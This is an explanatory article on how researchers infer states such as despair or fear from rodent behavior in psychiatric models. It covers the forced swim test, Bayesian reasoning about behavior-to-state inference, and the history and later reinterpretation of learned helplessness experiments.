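# Inferring inner states from behavior in animal models of psychiatric disorders

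## What are these tests, and what do they try to infer?

Animal models of psychiatric disorders are laboratory animals, mostly rats and mice, that researchers have bred, drugged, stressed or genetically altered to produce features of a human condition such as depression or an anxiety disorder. To see the effects, researchers give the animals short, standard tests that each measure one behavior, such as how long a rat floats in a tank of water it cannot leave or how much sugar water it drinks. They then treat the measurement as evidence about an inner state, a lasting internal condition such as fear or low mood that would explain many behaviors at once. Researchers have used these tests for decades to look for new medicines and to study how stress and genes affect the brain, and they have debated for nearly as long how much a few minutes of behavior can reveal about an animal's inner state.

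Psychiatrists diagnose people largely by talking to them. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) contrasts the clinical interview, which includes history and self-report, with the brief observation of an animal in a purpose-built maze or chamber. Researchers who breed a mouse with a gene for familial Alzheimer's disease can check its brain for the plaques that patients have. *Animal Models of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Nestler and Hyman, 2010) explains that depression has no known abnormality of molecules, cells or circuits that researchers could check for in the same way.

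That leaves the symptoms listed in the diagnostic manual, and a rat can show only some of them. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) reproduces a table in which the psychologist Paul Willner marked the symptoms of major depression that animals could in principle model. He marked loss of interest or pleasure and changes in appetite, sleep, movement, energy and concentration, but not depressed mood, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, or thoughts of death. The diagnosis also covers very different patients. Nestler and Hyman imagine one patient with low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and suicidal thoughts, and another who has lost all pleasure in things, gains weight, oversleeps, moves slowly and feels exhausted. Both have major depression but they share no symptoms, so a mouse built to resemble the first would look little like the second.

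Psychiatry uses rodents anyway, mainly because researchers can do so few experiments on living human brains. Animal research has contributed to some treatments. Juckel and Freund (2023), in *Animal Models for Mental Disorders*, note that researchers first saw the sedative effect of lithium, now a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, in guinea pigs and developed electroconvulsive therapy in pigs and dogs. Nestler and Hyman are more pessimistic, noting that the targets of all the major classes of psychiatric drugs trace back to medicines that clinicians found before 1960 by watching patients.

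These experiments repeatedly use a few groups of drugs. Tricyclics (older antidepressants, such as imipramine) and SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, such as escitalopram) block the proteins that carry chemical messengers called monoamines back into nerve cells after release. SSRIs act mainly on one monoamine, serotonin, while most tricyclics also act on noradrenaline. Patients usually take either kind for a week or two, often longer, before they feel better, and some never do. Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam, are fast-acting anxiolytics, or drugs that reduce anxiety. Ketamine is an anesthetic that blocks a receptor for the messenger glutamate, and low doses can relieve depression within hours.

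### Models and tests

Papers often use "model" and "test" interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. The model is the manipulation a researcher uses to bring about a condition in the animal, and the test is the measurement taken afterwards.

In *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States*, Pryce (2026) describes an experiment in which the model and the test are easy to tell apart. To create the model, researchers keep a young male mouse in the cages of aggressive males for 15 days. Each day a different aggressor attacks it for no more than a minute in total. A perforated divider then separates the two mice, but they can still see, hear and smell each other until the young mouse is moved the next day. The test begins a day or more after the last attack. The researchers put the mouse in a chamber and play a tone six times, each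 time with a mild shock to the paws. Later they play the tone without the shock and record how much of the time the mouse freezes. Mice that have never met an aggressor can take the same test.

The stressed mice froze more than the comparison mice. Pryce concludes only that long social stress makes mice over-responsive to threat, as people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or generalized anxiety often are. Pryce does not call the mice depressed. Pryce also cautions that the groups differed in their housing as well as in the attacks, since the comparison mice lived in pairs with a brother and the stressed mice lived beside a hostile mouse.

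The forced swim test, in which the researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water and times how long it floats, involves no such preparation and on its own is only a measurement. Some laboratories add a model by stressing the animals first. Molendijk and de Kloet (2021), in *Forced swim stressor*, found that researchers had done this in 40 percent of 212 swim-test papers from 2018 to 2020. Learned helplessness combines a model and a test, since the inescapable shocks at the start act as the model and the later chance to escape acts as the test.

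### Kinds of validity

Researchers usually judge models and tests by three kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the state that researchers say it measures. Predictive validity is how well a result predicts an outcome in people, most often whether a drug works. Face validity is how closely the animal's behavior resembles the symptoms of the disorder. For a model, construct validity instead concerns whether the manipulation brings about the condition in a way that matches the human illness.

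Willner gave the scheme its usual form in *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984), which reviewed 18 models. He could assess five of them only for predictive validity and seven for both predictive and face validity. Only six had even the potential to satisfy all three criteria. For Willner, a model with predictive validity should identify antidepressants of different chemical types, miss none that work, and not flag drugs that don't.

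Researchers disagree about which kind of validity matters most. Belzung and Lemoine, in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (2011), trace construct validity to work on psychological testing about thirty years before Willner, and they find that later authors rank the criteria in opposite orders, some putting prediction first and others construct validity. The ranking matters in practice because a test can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. A company screening thousands of compounds may not care why a test works, but someone studying whether a gene causes low mood has to consider why it does.

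### From behavior to state

In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2000) calls the basic inference the behavior-to-mind problem. An observer sees a behavior and infers a mental state. This is a problem because some other internal mechanism might produce the same behavior.

Call the behavior B and the state S. A researcher who thinks that despairing rats float has a view about P(B given S), the probability that a rat floats if it despairs. What the researcher wants to know is P(S given B), the probability that a rat despairs if it floats. These are different quantities. To get from one to the other takes two further numbers: how common the state was to begin with, P(S), and how often animals float without it, P(B given not S). Bayes' theorem puts them together:

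P(S given B) = P(B given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(B given S) × P(S) + P(B given not S) × P(not S)]

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the last of these. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rats are in state S (a prior probability of 0.2) and that 90 percent of those 200 show the behavior. In the table, only the rate of the behavior among the other 800 rats varies.

| Rats without S that show B | Rats with S showing B | Rats without S showing B | P(S given B) |
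|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 640 | 180 ÷ 820 = 0.22 |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 180 ÷ 260 = 0.69 |

Seeing the behavior raises the probability of the state from 0.20 to 0.22 in the first row and to 0.69 in the second. P(B given S) is the same in both rows, but the ratio of P(B given S) to P(B given not S) is barely above 1 in the first and 9 in the second. So an experimenter could prove that despairing rats float and still learn almost nothing about whether a particular floating rat is in despair, if other rats float almost as often.

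Brain-imaging researchers face the same difficulty when they infer a thought process from activity in a brain region, which is called reverse inference. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies the same theorem to this problem and adds that the prior probability always depends on the task. This is also true of rodent tests. Floating may be rare in one tank and nearly universal in another, so a rate measured in one can't be used for the other.

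Researchers can't measure P(B given not S) directly in rats because they can't tell beforehand which animals are despairing. The best substitute is probably to measure the behavior in healthy, unstressed animals, among which a depression-like condition should be rare. By that standard, floating alone is very weak evidence, since ordinary mice swim and climb at first but mostly float by the end of a six-minute session.

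Researchers rarely draw conclusions from one floating animal. They compare groups, so that B becomes "the treated animals floated longer than the untreated ones." This is an improvement because it cancels out the floating that all mice do. But the difference could still come from something other than S that the treatment changed.

### The drug argument

Much of the case for reading these tests as measures of mood comes from pharmacology. Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced the swim test in 1977, and Pryce quotes their reasoning. They thought that immobility, in which the animal floats and moves only enough to keep its head above water, indicated "a state of despair." They saw the fact that treatments for human depression reduced immobility as support for this view.

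Immobility responded selectively to treatment, and it would have been worthless as evidence if every drug had changed it. *Behavioural despair in rats*, the group's 1978 paper, reported that electroconvulsive shock also reduced immobility, while anxiolytics did not affect it and major tranquilizers increased it. Stimulants reduced it too, but at doses that made the rats more active in general, which the group took to distinguish them from antidepressants. The group concluded that immobility reflects lowered mood.

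The fact that antidepressants both relieve depression and reduce floating does not show that floating is a form of depression. Every drug has several effects on the body. To draw that conclusion, we would also need to know that the drug reduces floating through the same process by which it relieves depression, and the drug result cannot show this.

The premise clearly fails in one case from schizophrenia research. Laboratories once screened for antipsychotic drugs by looking for catalepsy, a state in which the animal stays frozen in an odd posture, though they did not take its absence as a sign of psychosis. The screen did pick out antipsychotics, but Nestler and Hyman recount that it did so by detecting the Parkinson-like movement problems those drugs cause as a side effect. Both the side effect and the benefit came from blocking the same dopamine receptor, so catalepsy could predict the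 benefit as long as every new drug worked in the same way.

There are three reasons to suspect something similar in the swim test. Antidepressants change the behavior after a single dose, or a few within a day, whereas patients need weeks of treatment to improve. The animals usually have no illness to treat. And researchers adopted the test because existing antidepressants changed behavior in it, so we would expect them to do so whatever floating means. In the terms of the last section, P(drug changes B given B reflects mood) may be high, but P(drug changes B given B reflects something else) is not low either.

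In 2010, Nestler and Hyman warned against treating drug screens as models of a disorder. They wrote that the forced swim test and the tail suspension test, in which a mouse hangs by its tail for six minutes, are "not models of depression at all." They described these tests as black boxes for screening compounds. If a compound changes behavior in the same way as a known drug, it earns a closer look. They accepted that use, but objected that researchers also took the same result, often without comment, as proof that a mutation had made a mouse depressed. The US National Institute of Mental Health, which Hyman had once directed, took a similar position in 2019, when a notice encouraged investigators to use animals to study questions about neurobiology rather than as models of particular disorders. A recent review, *Investigation of Potential Therapeutic Effects of New Rapid-Acting Antidepressant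 Drugs* (2026), describes an approach close to what Nestler and Hyman wanted, in which researchers first run quick screens on untreated animals and then use depression models only for the compounds that pass.

### Rival explanations

If the state did not change the behavior, the usual alternative explanations are more ordinary, such as learning. A rat that has swum for several minutes without finding a way out may have learned that swimming doesn't help. Pryce points out that this knowledge would be accurate and useful, and suggests testing for it by offering a rope or platform at different moments to see whether animals that have floated longer are less likely to use it. The standard swim test doesn't offer a rope or platform.

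Saving energy is closely related to learning, but an animal might rest between bouts of effort without having concluded anything about escape. Steru and colleagues, who introduced the tail suspension test in 1985, interpreted their results this way. They described a mouse that alternates between searching and waiting, without invoking despair, and proposed that antidepressants increase searching relative to waiting.

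General activity can also affect the result. A drug or mutation that makes mice restless everywhere will make them restless in water, so the stimulant result was a problem for the swim test from the start. Researchers can check for this by measuring the same animals' movement in a neutral place. Molendijk and de Kloet found that 74 percent of swim experiments in a sample from five journals included this check. In the other quarter or so, restlessness or sluggishness could account for the result.

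Sensory and motor changes can mislead in either direction. A mouse that cannot taste sugar will show no preference for it, however much pleasure it can feel. Benzodiazepines relax muscles and sedate as well as calm, so a change in how an animal moves through a maze after a dose may not reflect a change in fear. Pryce's study of stressed mice included a decent control for this kind of problem. The stressed mice might have frozen more because the shocks hurt them more, but the researchers also measured how far each mouse moved in response to the shock itself and found no difference between the groups. Greater pain is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it remains unclear what exactly the stress had changed.

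The last candidate is the setup: the temperature of the water, the brightness of the room, or what happened to the animal earlier in the week. Laboratories often run several tests on the same animals. Where papers combined the swim test with tail suspension or a sugar-preference test and gave the order, the swim came last three times out of four, so those animals had already been through other procedures. About half of the papers that combined these tests did not give the order, Molendijk and de Kloet report.

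## What does learned helplessness show?

Learned helplessness is an animal's failure to escape something painful after it has experienced pain it could not stop. Researchers long thought the animal had learned that nothing it did mattered, and many treated the effect as a model of depression. The experiments have a better control than most tests in this field, but two of their designers concluded almost fifty years later that they had been wrong about what the animals learned.

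In Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, two graduate students trained dogs to associate a tone with a shock, then discovered by accident that most of the dogs could not learn a simple escape task. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, left out the tone to see what the shocks did alone. They strapped each dog into a hammock and, in the main condition, gave it 64 five-second shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. The dog could do nothing to stop them. A day later they put the dog in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. On each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping later. If it did not jump, the trial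 ended a minute after the lights dimmed.

Each group had eight dogs with ten trials each, so a group could fail at most 80 times. Dogs with no earlier shocks failed 16 times, and dogs from the main condition failed 68 times. Dogs that had received 640 half-second shocks failed 55 times, and dogs that had received 64 failed 42 times, though the last figure did not differ reliably from that of the unshocked dogs. The previously shocked dogs ran about at first, as other dogs do, but soon fell silent and stayed put until the shock stopped. They could jump, since some crossed the barrier between trials.

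Overmier and Seligman tested two simple explanations. The first was that the dogs had grown used to shock, in which case a stronger one should have got them moving. Dogs given a shock about 40 percent stronger in the shuttle box still failed 54 times. The second was that the dogs had found a way of moving in the hammock that dulled the pain, and kept doing it in the box. To test this, the researchers paralyzed eight dogs with curare during the hammock shocks. These dogs failed 47 times, compared with 13 for dogs given curare but no hammock shocks. The effect did not last. Dogs tested in the shuttle box after 24 hours failed 57 times, while those tested after 48 hours failed 18 times.

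### Separating the shock from the lack of control

These comparisons could not show whether the dogs failed because of the shocks or because they had been unable to stop them. To find out, Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group were shocked in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group received the same number of shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group had taken, on average, to end the corresponding shock. The third group received no shocks in the hammock.

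In the shuttle box a day later, the yoked group failed to escape an average of 7.25 times in ten trials, compared with 2.63 for the escape group and 2.25 for the unshocked group. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed at least nine times. When retested a week later, five of those six failed on every trial.

The escape and yoked groups had been through much the same pain, fatigue and handling, so these cannot easily explain why only the yoked dogs failed. The groups differed in whether the dogs could control the shocks. A test on a single group, such as the standard swim test, cannot separate the effect of lacking control from the effects of everything else that happens to the animal. In the terms used earlier, the escape group provides a fair estimate of P(B given not S), because it shows how often dogs fail after the same shocks when they had control over them.

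In 1967 the researchers matched the yoked and escape groups only on average, although *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes each yoked dog as having a partner whose panel presses ended the shock for both. The researchers also dropped two dogs from the escape group for failing to learn the panel press, which might have left that group with the better learners. One of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box, and the other was too ill to test. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the nearly threefold difference, and later three-group experiments in rats, mice and people gave the same pattern.

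Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, report that about two thirds of some 150 dogs became helpless after inescapable shock. The other third escaped like normal dogs, and none showed an intermediate result. About 5 percent of dogs that had never received inescapable shock also failed to escape.

### The original explanation

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference to the shock. They defined control by comparing two probabilities, P(outcome given action) and P(outcome given no action). If a shock stops early 50% of the time when the dog presses a panel and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the dog has some control. If both probabilities are 50%, pressing makes no difference, and if the same is true of everything the dog can do, the shock is uncontrollable. The proposal was bold at the time because behaviorists assumed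 that animals learn only from what follows an action, not from what happens when they do nothing.

On this account, the dog learns that the two probabilities are equal and expects the same in new places, so it has less reason to try and is slow to notice when an action works. Maier and Seligman describe dogs that sat through three or four shocks, jumped the barrier and escaped, and then went back to sitting through the shocks. A dog without earlier shocks learns quickly after one success.

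The theory also suggested ways to prevent and undo the effect. Nine dogs that had practiced escaping in the shuttle box before the hammock shocks escaped normally afterwards. Nine others first received uncontrollable shocks in the same box, which did not protect them. The dogs with escape practice also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more often than dogs new to shock did. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) found that repeatedly forcing helpless dogs through the escape response reduced their failures to escape.

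### From dogs to depressed people

Hiroto (1974) repeated the three-group experiment with college students, using loud noise instead of shock. Some students could stop the noise by pressing a button and some could not. All then faced a noise they could stop by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most of those who had been unable to stop the earlier noise sat through this one too. Students did worse if Hiroto had told them that the outcome depended on chance, or if they generally believed that luck governed their lives.

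Hiroto and Seligman (1975) then tested whether helplessness carried over from one kind of task to another. Students who had worked on insoluble problems later failed to escape noise, and students who had heard inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams. Hiroto and Seligman suggested that helplessness might be an induced "trait." That suggestion went beyond their evidence, because a trait would have to last and appear outside the laboratory.

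The link to depression came mainly from studies by Miller and Seligman. In one, they scrambled the letters of every anagram in the same order and counted how many a student solved in a row before noticing the pattern.

| Earlier noise | Students without depression | Depressed students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Inescapable | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Escapable | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Depressed students who had heard no noise did about as badly as other students who had heard inescapable noise. *Learned Helplessness and Depression* therefore proposed helplessness as a model of reactive depression, which is depression brought on by events. But two groups can get the same score for different reasons, and Gencturk and Unal note that the experiment could not identify a common cause. With hindsight, the most interesting result may be that depressed students who had been able to stop the noise did almost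 as well as anyone (bottom right figure). The experience of control seems to have helped them.

Gencturk and Unal recount several early objections to the theory. Costello argued that it could not cover the many causes and symptoms of depression. Rizley found that depressed people tend to hold themselves more responsible for outcomes than other people do, which is odd if they believe their actions make no difference. Depue and Monroe added that helplessness might apply only to some patients, because patients vary so much.

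In 1978 Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale revised the theory in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*. They proposed that the effects of lacking control depend on how people explain it, so someone who blames a lasting flaw in their own character should fare worse than someone who blames an unfair exam. This answered some of the objections, but it also separated the human theory from the animal experiments, because researchers cannot find out how a rat explains its lack of control. Laboratories still went on using inescapable shock to produce "depression-like behavior" in rodents.

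### Rival explanations in the 1970s

Other researchers doubted that the animals had learned anything about control. Jay Weiss and colleagues proposed that severe, inescapable shock uses up noradrenaline in the brain, leaving the animal unable to move enough to escape. Maier and Seligman reviewed the 12 experiments that Weiss's group offered as evidence in a 1976 paper. In the first, rats swam for a few minutes in water at either 2°C or 28°C. Only cold swims deplete noradrenaline. Half an hour later, the rats from the cold water were very slow to learn to cross a shuttle box, while the others learned normally.

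The later experiments fitted this idea. A higher barrier made the deficit worse, while rats that only had to poke their noses through a hole had no trouble. The deficit disappeared after 14 sessions of cold water or shock, by which time the stress no longer lowered noradrenaline. A drug that depletes noradrenaline and related chemicals made rats perform badly, and a drug that prevents the breakdown of these chemicals protected rats from the effect of shock.

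Maier and Seligman replied that Weiss had studied a different phenomenon. Rats came out of the near-freezing water limp and had difficulty righting themselves. Jackson and Maier found that the deficit was gone after 24 hours, the usual delay before testing in helplessness experiments. Weiss's group had also used 150 shocks of 4 milliamps, whereas helplessness experiments with rats used 64 to 80 shocks of 1 milliamp. With the milder shocks, the deficit remained after 10 or 15 daily sessions. These are good replies, although several rest on data that Maier, Seligman and their colleagues had not yet published. Maier and Seligman accepted that Weiss was probably right about his own experiments.

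Other researchers proposed that the animals had learned to keep still. Bracewell and Black argued that struggling makes a shock hurt more, so the animal learns not to struggle. In 1976 Glazer and Weiss proposed a version called learned inactivity, in which a rat thrashes when a long shock begins and then moves less, so the shock tends to end while the rat is still, and the relief rewards stillness. In support, they found lasting deficits only after longer shocks, even when shorter shocks added up to the same total exposure. Their account does not easily explain why half-second shocks impaired Overmier and Seligman's dogs, though dogs may differ from rats.

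Maier had already run an experiment in 1970 that bears on all such explanations. He trained dogs to end a shock by holding almost perfectly still. If stillness were the problem, these dogs should have done at least as badly in the shuttle box as any others. They were slow to start, but all of them eventually learned to jump, whereas half of the yoked dogs never learned in 12 days of testing.

Experiments with rats gave the original theory its best support. Rats run across a shuttle box so readily when shocked that earlier inescapable shocks make little difference. Seligman and Beagley (1975), in *Learned helplessness in the rat*, found a deficit when rats had to press a bar three times to end the shock, but not when fewer presses were enough. The extra effort could have explained this, so Maier and Testa varied the effort and the clarity of the task separately. Rats that had received inescapable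 shocks failed when they had to cross the box twice, but learned as well as other rats if the shock paused for one second after the first crossing. They also failed when a single crossing was enough but the shock ended a second late. The pause made the connection between running and relief easier to notice without reducing the physical effort, so the rats' difficulty seems to have been partly in learning.

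### The reversal

The three-group result has two possible explanations. Uncontrollable shock may teach an animal that it is powerless, while controllable shock teaches it nothing harmful. Alternatively, prolonged shock may make any animal passive unless it learns that it has control. Both explanations predict that the yoked animals will fail to escape and the other two groups will succeed, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Seligman and Maier had assumed the first explanation because only the yoked dogs behaved unusually.

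In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman changed their view and argued that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. They based this on experiments, many from Maier's laboratory, that traced the effect through the brains of rats. The rats sit in small boxes with electrodes on their tails. One rat can end each shock by turning a wheel with its front paws, which also ends the shock for its yoked partner.

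Much of the evidence concerns the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that supplies serotonin to regions involved in fear, flight and learning. As Baratta and colleagues summarize it, inescapable shock activates the nucleus's serotonin cells much more than escapable shock does. For several days afterwards, the cells overreact, so that even five minutes with a young rat causes a large release of serotonin. Destroying the nucleus prevented the later failures to escape, and so did quieting its serotonin cells during either the shocks or the later test. When researchers activated the cells with a drug and gave no shocks, the rats behaved as if they had been through inescapable shock. This result is hard to reconcile with the original theory, because those rats had no opportunity to learn that shock was uncontrollable.

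The inputs that excite the serotonin cells were equally active whether or not the rat could control the shock. The difference came from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that can inhibit these cells. Escapable shock activated the pathway from this region to the raphe nucleus more than yoked shock did.

Researchers then separated control from the brain activity that usually goes with it. They silenced the medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks. Rats with a working wheel still learned to turn it as quickly as before, but later failed to escape, like yoked rats. Silencing had no effect on the yoked rats. When the researchers activated the region in yoked rats, those rats later escaped well, although they had never controlled the shocks.

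Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex had no effect in the yoked rats, which is particularly damaging to the original theory. If yoked rats become passive because they work out that their actions are useless, and they use this region to do so, silencing it should have protected them. A defender of the theory could reply that the rats use another region, but would then have to say which one.

Control also had lasting benefits. Rats that had been able to stop shocks in adolescence resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. Adult rats that had been able to stop shocks resisted the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat took place on a different floor with different experimenters. Blocking protein production in the prefrontal cortex after the controllable shocks removed the long-term protection.

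The new account also explains why the effect of a single session usually fades. The receptors that normally restrain the serotonin cells become less sensitive after inescapable shock and recover within a few days. Weiss had also attributed the effect to a temporary chemical change, so in this respect he was closer to the truth than he had seemed in 1976. But the account does not explain why Seligman and Beagley's rats still failed a week after one session, or why Seligman and Groves found the same in dogs after four sessions.

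The effect of controllability has held up. Animals that receive nearly identical shocks behave differently later depending on whether they could stop them, at least in male rats, which supplied most of the circuit evidence. The claim that passive animals have learned that they are powerless has not held up. The term "depression-like" is also too broad for the behavior. According to Baratta and colleagues, escapable and inescapable shock equally reduce rats' preference for sugar water and their daily running, and equally raise their stress hormones. Control therefore affects whether a rat later tries to escape, but not these other supposed signs of depression.

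### Disputes since the reversal

A newer experiment tested whether control over shocks does more than cancel out their harm. Rats competed for a single warm spot on a cold cage floor. Those that had been able to stop shocks a week earlier held the spot longer than unshocked rats, while yoked rats did no worse than the unshocked ones. The original theory did not predict that rats would benefit from escapable shock, but the result fits the 1967 finding that dogs kept pressing useless panels after they had practiced escaping.

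The human evidence fits the new account less well. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* (2021) still treats the lack of connection between actions and results as the cause of helplessness in people, and considers exposure to a stressor alone an unlikely cause. Hiroto and Seligman's insoluble problems may have been frustrating, but they were much milder than a long series of tail shocks, and it is not obvious why they would set off an unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events. Perhaps people and rats become passive for different reasons. The older view also persists in work on animals. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes helplessness as something animals learn from failed attempts to escape.

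Researchers also disagree about whether female rodents are resistant to helplessness. Gencturk and Unal report that some at first thought they were, because females tend to do better than males in active avoidance tasks, but later studies found escape failures in female rats and mice. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites a study in which 22 percent of mice became helpless, regardless of sex.

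Baratta and colleagues found that female rats turned the wheel as efficiently as males, but later failed to escape whether or not they had been able to stop the shocks. This would not count as learned helplessness under the definition Maier and Seligman used in 1976, because control made no difference. The original theory could explain the result only if females learned that they were powerless while ending one shock after another. The new account requires only that their brains did not register the control in the way that protects males.

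There is some evidence that control over shock fails to protect female rats because of how they learn to escape it. Rats can learn an action by tracking what it achieves or as a habit, and the two kinds of learning use different brain circuits. Females relied more on the habit circuit during escapable shock, apparently because dopamine in their prefrontal cortex rose and stayed high. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, the females used the other circuit, and having control over the shock protected them. Baratta and colleagues suspect that the wheel task may encourage habits in females, and propose trying tasks that tie effort more closely to the result.

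## Is a floating rat in despair or coping?

The forced swim test also traps an animal in an unpleasant situation, but no group of rats gets a way out, so it lacks the comparison that made the helplessness experiments informative. Roger Porsolt's group got the idea while teaching rats to navigate a water maze. Petit-Demouliere, Chenu and Bourin (2005), in *Forced swimming test in mice*, recount that most of the rats found the exit within ten minutes, while others stopped struggling and floated. The group turned this observation into a test by putting rats in water with no exit.

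### The procedure

The rat version takes two days. On the first day, a researcher puts a rat in a cylinder of water at about 25°C for 15 minutes, then dries it and returns it to its home cage. In the original version of the test, the water was 15 cm deep. After 24 hours, the researcher puts the rat back in the cylinder for five minutes and times how long it is immobile. Some laboratories also record how soon it starts to float. In drug studies, researchers usually dose the rats between the two sessions.

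A rat that stops swimming can still breathe because its mouth and nose stay above the surface, according to NC3Rs' *Forced swim test* (2024), a position paper from a British organization that promotes alternatives to animal experiments. In one experiment, untreated rats were immobile for about 30 percent of the first five minutes, 50 percent of the next five and 70 percent of the last five. When retested, they began to float almost at once and were immobile for about 70 percent of the time.

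The mouse version has only one session. Petit-Demouliere and colleagues quote the procedure from Porsolt's 1977 paper on mice. The researcher injects a mouse with a drug, and an hour later drops it into a cylinder 10 cm wide, filled with 6 cm of water at 21–23°C, and leaves it there for six minutes. The researcher ignores the first two minutes, when mice seldom float, and counts immobility in the other four.

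Gencturk and Unal give two reasons for the shorter version: mice start to float sooner than rats, and swimming seems to stress them more. They also report Armario's objection that researchers should not use different procedures for rats and mice to measure the same thing. A rat's score depends partly on what it remembers from the day before, whereas a mouse usually has no earlier swim to remember.

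The tail suspension test is the most similar to the swim test. It measures how long a mouse hung by its tail stays still. This avoids the chilling that water can cause, but the test is unsuitable for adult rats because they are so heavy that hanging by the tail would hurt them.

### Why Porsolt spoke of despair

Porsolt and colleagues thought that a floating rat had learned that it could not escape and had resigned itself to the situation. But a rat could learn that the tank has no exit without feeling hopeless, so evidence that it has learned this does little to establish how it feels.

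The evidence for the emotional claim came mostly from treatments. *Behavioural despair in rats* reported that antidepressants reduced floating at doses that made rats less active in an open arena, so the drugs were not simply making the animals restless. Enriched housing also reduced floating, as did REM sleep deprivation, which psychiatrists had used to treat depression. The group also checked whether the rats were just too cold to move. Forced swimming did lower their body temperature considerably. But Porsolt, Deniel and Jalfre (1979), in *Forced swimming in rats*, found that the antidepressant imipramine reduced floating without preventing the drop in temperature, so cold alone could not explain the floating.

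### Rescue, familiarity and escape

In 1978, "Swimming Rats and Human Depression," by Hawkins and colleagues, challenged the idea that floating rats are in despair. They recorded how rats switched between swimming, shaking their heads, struggling, diving, climbing and floating, and concluded that floating kept the rats alive while using less energy than swimming. According to De Kloet and Molendijk's *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* (2016), Hawkins and colleagues also observed that the rats floated immediately at the retest but defecated less, which researchers commonly take as a sign of less fear. They suggested that the rats were calmer because someone had rescued them the day before.

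If the first swim had taught the rat that its situation was hopeless, one would not expect it to become calmer. But a rat could become less afraid and more despondent at the same time, because fear and despair are different states.

Hawkins and colleagues also saw that rats could learn to stand on their hind legs and tails in the tank. This is a practical problem for the early experiments because a rat propped up on the bottom may look much like one that is floating. Laboratories now usually make the water 30 cm deep, which prevents rats from standing.

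In reply, Porsolt accepted that the procedure was "not a model for depression in the rat" but maintained that it reflected some aspects of depressed mood. He also cited the effect of electroconvulsive shock, but that effect does not explain the behavior Hawkins described.

Borsini and colleagues then tested whether rats need a bad experience in the water before they float more. Rats that were allowed to get used to the cylinder before the test later floated more than other rats, even when the cylinder had been empty or had held only 4 cm of water. One suggested explanation is that animals make fewer emergency responses in places they know. The result does not rule out learning about escape, because the rats in the empty cylinder might have learned that they could not climb the walls. But it does show that researchers can increase floating without first putting a rat through anything likely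 to make it despair.

O'Neill and Valentino compared escapable and inescapable swims, which the standard test does not do. On the first day, one group of rats swam in water they could escape, a second group swam for the same length of time with no escape, and a third did not swim. A day later, all three groups took the usual test. Both groups that had swum on the first day floated longer than the third group, and they did not differ from each other. Molendijk and de Kloet describe the escape route as available at the retest, but it was available in the first session. The correct timing makes the result stronger evidence against the despair reading, because rats that had already escaped had no reason to conclude that they could not.

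In a second experiment, O'Neill and Valentino gave rats the same kinds of first swim and then had them press a bar three times to end a shock. Seligman and Beagley had found that rats do badly at a task like this after inescapable shock. But the rats from the inescapable swim were no slower than the others, so whatever they had learned in the water did not make them give up elsewhere. The study's main weakness is that the escape task in the water may not have given the rats a clear experience of control. If it didn't, we would expect the first two groups to float equally long whether floating is despair or coping.

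### Who sinks, and what rats remember

Nishimura and colleagues kept rats in the water for two hours and compared those that sank with those that did not. The rats that stayed up did so by floating. Rats that floated less and swam and struggled more in the first 15 minutes were more likely to sink later.

This is good evidence that floating helps a rat survive, but weaker evidence about why a rat floats. Some rats may be more buoyant, which would let them float early and also keep them from sinking. Floating could also be useful to a rat in despair, just as fleeing is useful to a rat that is afraid.

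De Pablo and colleagues studied memory with a device that automatically recorded the rats' movements. By de Kloet and Molendijk's account, rats floated more as they gained experience of the test. Anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making the proteins needed for lasting memories, reduced floating at the retest, as did antidepressants given after the first session. Gencturk and Unal describe the opposite effect of experience, but their version does not fit with Borsini's findings or with the increase in floating that laboratories normally see between the first session and the retest.

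Antidepressants could reduce floating by impairing the rats' memory of the first swim, without improving their mood. That would weaken the drug argument, but memory loss cannot be the whole explanation, because antidepressants also reduce floating an hour after injection in mice that have never swum before and so have no earlier swim to forget.

Some evidence from mice also goes against the memory account. *The co-relationship between immobility as a depressive model and learning* reports an experiment with two drugs, scopolamine and cycloheximide. Both impaired memory in a separate test, in which mice have to remember to stay out of a place where they got a shock, but neither changed floating. The researchers concluded that floating reflected despair more than learning. That conclusion goes well beyond a negative result, but the researchers had shown that the drugs worked, so it is fair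 to doubt whether De Pablo's finding in rats also holds for mice. In the same study, mice of two strains floated longer after an electric shock, but they also moved much less in general, which could account for the extra floating.

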